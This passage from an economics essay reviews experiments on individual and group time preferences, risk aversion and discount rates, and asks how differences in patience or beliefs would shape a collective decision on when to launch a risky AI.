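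The example also uses the experts' answers for a purpose they weren't meant to serve. Many respondents probably chose γ by thinking about how to share consumption between generations, and might choose another value for a gamble with everyone's life. Most did not follow the textbook formula when they recommended a rate. On average, respondents wanted governments to give about 60% of the weight to justice towards future generations and the rest to expected returns on financial assets. Their answers are therefore partly ethical advice, not just a measure of their own patience.

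Official practice also depends on judgements like these. The UK Government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the formula for the country's current discount rate. The formula uses a ρ of 0.5%, a γ of 1 and growth of 2% a year, which together give 2.5%, and then adds one further allowance.

### What choices about money leave out

A person may take 100 euros today over 110 next year because they have an expensive debt to repay or doubt that the researcher will pay, rather than because they are impatient. Jackson and Yariv point out that delaying a payment need not delay anyone's consumption, because people can borrow or draw on savings in the meantime. Experiments that offer such choices may therefore partly measure interest rates and credit limits. Published estimates of people's discount rates run from below 1% a year to over 1,000%. *Fickle groups* (Chaudhry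 and Hussain, 2024) reports that when researchers carefully controlled for the reliability and inconvenience of later payments, inconsistent choices about money almost vanished on average.

Small gambles also reveal little about γ. Suppose Lena has a γ of 1, Carl has a γ of 3, and each spends 10,000 euros a year. A researcher offers them a coin toss for 100 euros and asks what sure payment they would find just as good. If they treat the prize as extra consumption this year, Lena should answer 49.88 euros and Carl 49.63. Although their answers differ by only 0.25 euros, Lena would accept a 36.4% risk of extinction for an AI that brings 10% growth, while Carl would accept only 1.9%.

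Real people often give much lower answers than either of these, so their choices must reflect something besides γ, such as a dislike of ending up with nothing. That dislike may or may not carry over to a gamble on human survival. The survey's gambles also affect only the person answering and can't leave them worse off, whereas a launch could kill them, everyone they love and all later generations. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a much longer life, and questions about coin tosses for money can't show whether he is right.

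The surveys show that people's time preferences and risk attitudes differ widely, and that these differences are related to how people live. Researchers have to add assumptions to turn the answers into discount rates and values of γ, as Dong and colleagues did for climate policy, and further assumptions to apply those values to extinction.

### Volunteers acting as planners

Jackson and Yariv tested how people choose for others who differ in patience. In a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, 60 volunteers each made 38 choices on behalf of groups of three.

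The experimenters couldn't control the volunteers' own patience, so they used coloured tokens in place of dates. A blue token stood for consumption now, a red one for consumption one period later and a grey one for consumption two periods later. To a group member with a discount factor of 0.9, these were worth 1 cent, 0.9 cents and 0.81 cents. After each round the computer paired the volunteers at random, and each received what their partner had chosen for one of the three group members. They earned $39 on average, plus $5 for turning up.

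In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2 and the second had 0.9. The third member got the same payment whatever the planner did.

| Option | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens one period later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens two periods later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

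Someone who adds up the payments takes the 105 tokens when they are available now, but waits for the 160 when both options come one period later. More than a third of the volunteers did this. Across all three such pairs of choices, three-quarters of the volunteers showed present bias and only one person, less than 2% of the group, was consistent. Volunteers choosing by coin toss would have looked consistent one time in eight, so the inconsistency was systematic and not just carelessness.

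Jackson and Yariv also found that the volunteers differed in how they weighed people against each other. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total. The rest also disliked inequality, most of them only slightly, but between 15% and 25% put so much weight on equality that the total hardly mattered. People therefore disagree about how to combine preferences as well as about the preferences themselves, which makes it harder to defend any particular set of welfare weights as what the public would want.

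The experiment's main weakness is that nobody had to wait for a payment. In the main sessions, the volunteers saw only the payments that each option would bring, without tokens or discount factors. Choices were much the same in other sessions that did show tokens and discount factors. So the experiment tests how people trade off one person's gain against another's. It confirms that many of them add up payoffs, which produces present bias.

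Millner and Heal object that the experiment can't show whether planners break their plans, because all the choices took place at a single time. The choices show that the volunteers violated stationarity, but any planner who takes account of different people's patience must do that. To test time consistency, the experimenters would have had to let a planner choose a plan, give the group its first payment, and then ask the planner to choose again from the remaining options. A planner with shifting weights could have made every choice in the table and still kept to the plan.

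### Groups that choose again later

Chaudhry and Hussain asked 425 women employed as community health workers in Pakistan to decide twice how to divide household visits between two days. Such visits, to collect data on family planning, are part of the women's normal job. They first decided when one day was a week ahead and the other two weeks ahead, then made the same decisions again when the first day arrived. Each visit on the first day reduced the number due on the second, at a rate that varied between 0.4 and 1.8. The women decided both alone and in randomly formed pairs, and knew that one of their decisions would determine how much work they did.

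People deciding alone assigned about 9% fewer visits to the first day when they chose on that day than when they chose a week ahead. For pairs, the reduction was 13%. The more present-biased member had more influence on the pair's choices, though differences in patience and bargaining power also mattered.

This evidence is closer to the case of a government that has promised a costly pause, because the women faced real work and could go back on a real plan. It also shows that differences in patience are only part of the problem. Most of the reversal occurred even when people decided alone, whereas the planner in the theorem breaks its plans even though every citizen would keep to their own.

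An experiment with larger groups in France found the opposite. Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, brought 60 people to a laboratory three times, four weeks apart. Participants said what sooner payment they would value as much as 100 euros four or eight weeks later. They also answered in groups of five, for 500 euros to share equally. Each group held four anonymous straw polls before each decision, and then the median vote became the group's answer.

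In a study by Denant-Boemont and colleagues, people deciding alone gave a patient answer 42% of the time, meaning they would accept an earlier payment only if it equaled the full later amount. Groups did so 81% of the time. Groups also kept to their earlier decisions, while individuals tended to depart from theirs. The researchers then calculated what a planner would have chosen by combining the members' private answers. These choices were inconsistent on several measures, typically by 3% or 4%.

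The groups were consistent mainly because they had stopped discounting. Anyone who values 500 euros in eight weeks as much as 500 euros today has no reason to change their mind as the date approaches. The straw polls seem to have created a bandwagon effect. The group's decision was more patient than the member's own in 54% of cases and less patient in only 8%. Most of the patient participants got what they wanted in most decisions, but no impatient participant did. The experiment suggests that discussion can eliminate disagreement about patience, at least for modest sums and delays of a few weeks. It doesn't show how a group would behave if its members continued to disagree.

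The comparison with the planner is also weaker evidence against planners than it appears. Many participants were inconsistent individually, so a planner who combined their answers would have reproduced some of that inconsistency. The experiment had only 12 groups, and missing participants reduced the planner comparison to nine.

The voting rule may also have helped the groups, because they chose a single number. In other sessions, Jackson and Yariv had people vote on whole streams of tokens, and these votes often produced cycles, much as the theory predicts. A society that votes only on a launch date is more like the French groups than a society that votes on a long programme of pauses, restrictions and relaunches.

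Denant-Boemont and colleagues review several other studies in which couples, or groups of three to seven people, were more patient when deciding together than when deciding alone. In one of these studies, groups were more patient when they had to agree unanimously than when they decided by majority. Unlike these groups, the pairs in Chaudhry and Hussain's study were more present-biased than individuals. Chaudhry and Hussain attribute the difference to the earlier studies' use of money and of groups people had formed themselves, such as married couples. Spouses may have chosen each other partly for similar tastes, or grown alike over the years.

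The temptation to put off work differs from the temptation to take money early, and an AI launch could involve either. If people expect quick rewards from a launch, a group discussion like those in France might help them wait for a safer one. If the launch requires a painful transition, or the pause requires hard safety work, people may behave more like the health workers and postpone the unpleasant part.

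### What couples buy

Laboratory and field experiments are short, but households plan together for years. Even spouses with the same tastes may have reason to plan differently if one expects to outlive the other. Jackson and Yariv cite a Canadian estimate that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to have about 50% more years left than he does, because women live longer and tend to marry older men.

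Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014), in *Consume now or later?*, examined the spending of 2,083 married couples in Spain between 1985 and 1997. For each couple, they had four consecutive quarters of purchases of food, clothing, transport, heating and other nondurable goods. They tested whether any utility function with one constant discount factor could explain what a couple bought as prices changed, rather than estimating a particular function.

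Only 14% of the couples passed this test. Random purchases would have passed about 15% of the time, so the model of a couple as one consistent person did no better than chance. Errors in the recorded prices or quantities did not seem to explain the failures. People who lived alone fitted the model significantly better, which suggests that the failures came at least partly from combining two people's preferences.

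When Adams and colleagues allowed spouses to have different discount rates, they could explain the purchases of 97.2% of the couples. Explaining older couples' purchases required a smaller difference between the spouses' rates. The improvement is impressive, but a model with more freedom will always fit more behaviour, and four quarters of purchases provide few opportunities to reject it. The result shows only that two people with consistent time preferences could have made these purchases.

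Adams and colleagues conclude that differences in patience make households inconsistent over time. Millner and Heal draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The more successful model includes couples who agree on an efficient plan and keep to it, with the more patient spouse's wishes counting for more as the years pass. These couples fail the first test only because it requires them not just to keep their plans but also to rank future spending the same way every year.

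On this reading, many couples may behave like Millner and Heal's planner with shifting weights. That would encourage anyone who wants a lasting agreement between patient and impatient people. But spouses know each other, can trade favours and usually expect to stay together, which is less true of governments and their voters.

### Preferences or beliefs about AI

None of these surveys and experiments included questions about AI. No study seems to have measured discount rates, risk aversion and views on AI policy in the same people, so we don't know how much of the disagreement about AI comes from differences in discount rates or risk aversion.

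Opinion polls that ask only whether to slow down can't fill this gap, because Tom, Mei and Omar would all answer yes for different reasons. Breaking the answers down by group is of limited help. If women favored slowing AI more than men did, their lower willingness to take risks could explain it, but they might also expect more harm. If poorer people wanted to go faster, it might be because they have more to gain, as Jones argues, or because they trust the technology more.

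We can at least ask how large each kind of difference would have to be to change a decision. In the opening example, Ruth launches now instead of waiting a year for the risk to fall to 6%. Any one of the following changes would make her wait:

| What changes | Ruth's value | Value at which she would wait |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of launching today | 10% | above 12.7% |
| γ | 1 | above 1.36 |
| Discount rate | 25% | below 13.6% |

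Beliefs about AI easily differ by this much. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, changing the question's wording moved the median estimate of existential risk from 5% to 10%. The experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues also differ in γ by more than enough to split them. They would not split over patience, because the highest rate of time preference any of them gave was 8%, and with Ruth's beliefs and γ they would all wait. Some members of the public, whose measured rates are often far higher, might side with Ruth.

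The example suggests that disputes among experts over a year's delay are more likely to come from their beliefs and their attitudes to great wealth than from impatience. Patience could matter much more in a choice between launching and never launching. Because the example is invented, it doesn't show which kind of disagreement matters most in reality.

A better survey would ask people to estimate the danger, then ask them to suppose it was a fixed figure, such as 5%. If most of their disagreement disappeared, it would have come from different beliefs about the danger, and some of their apparent agreement might disappear too. Varying the promised benefits and when they arrive would then help separate risk aversion from impatience. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would concern survival rather than a few hundred euros.
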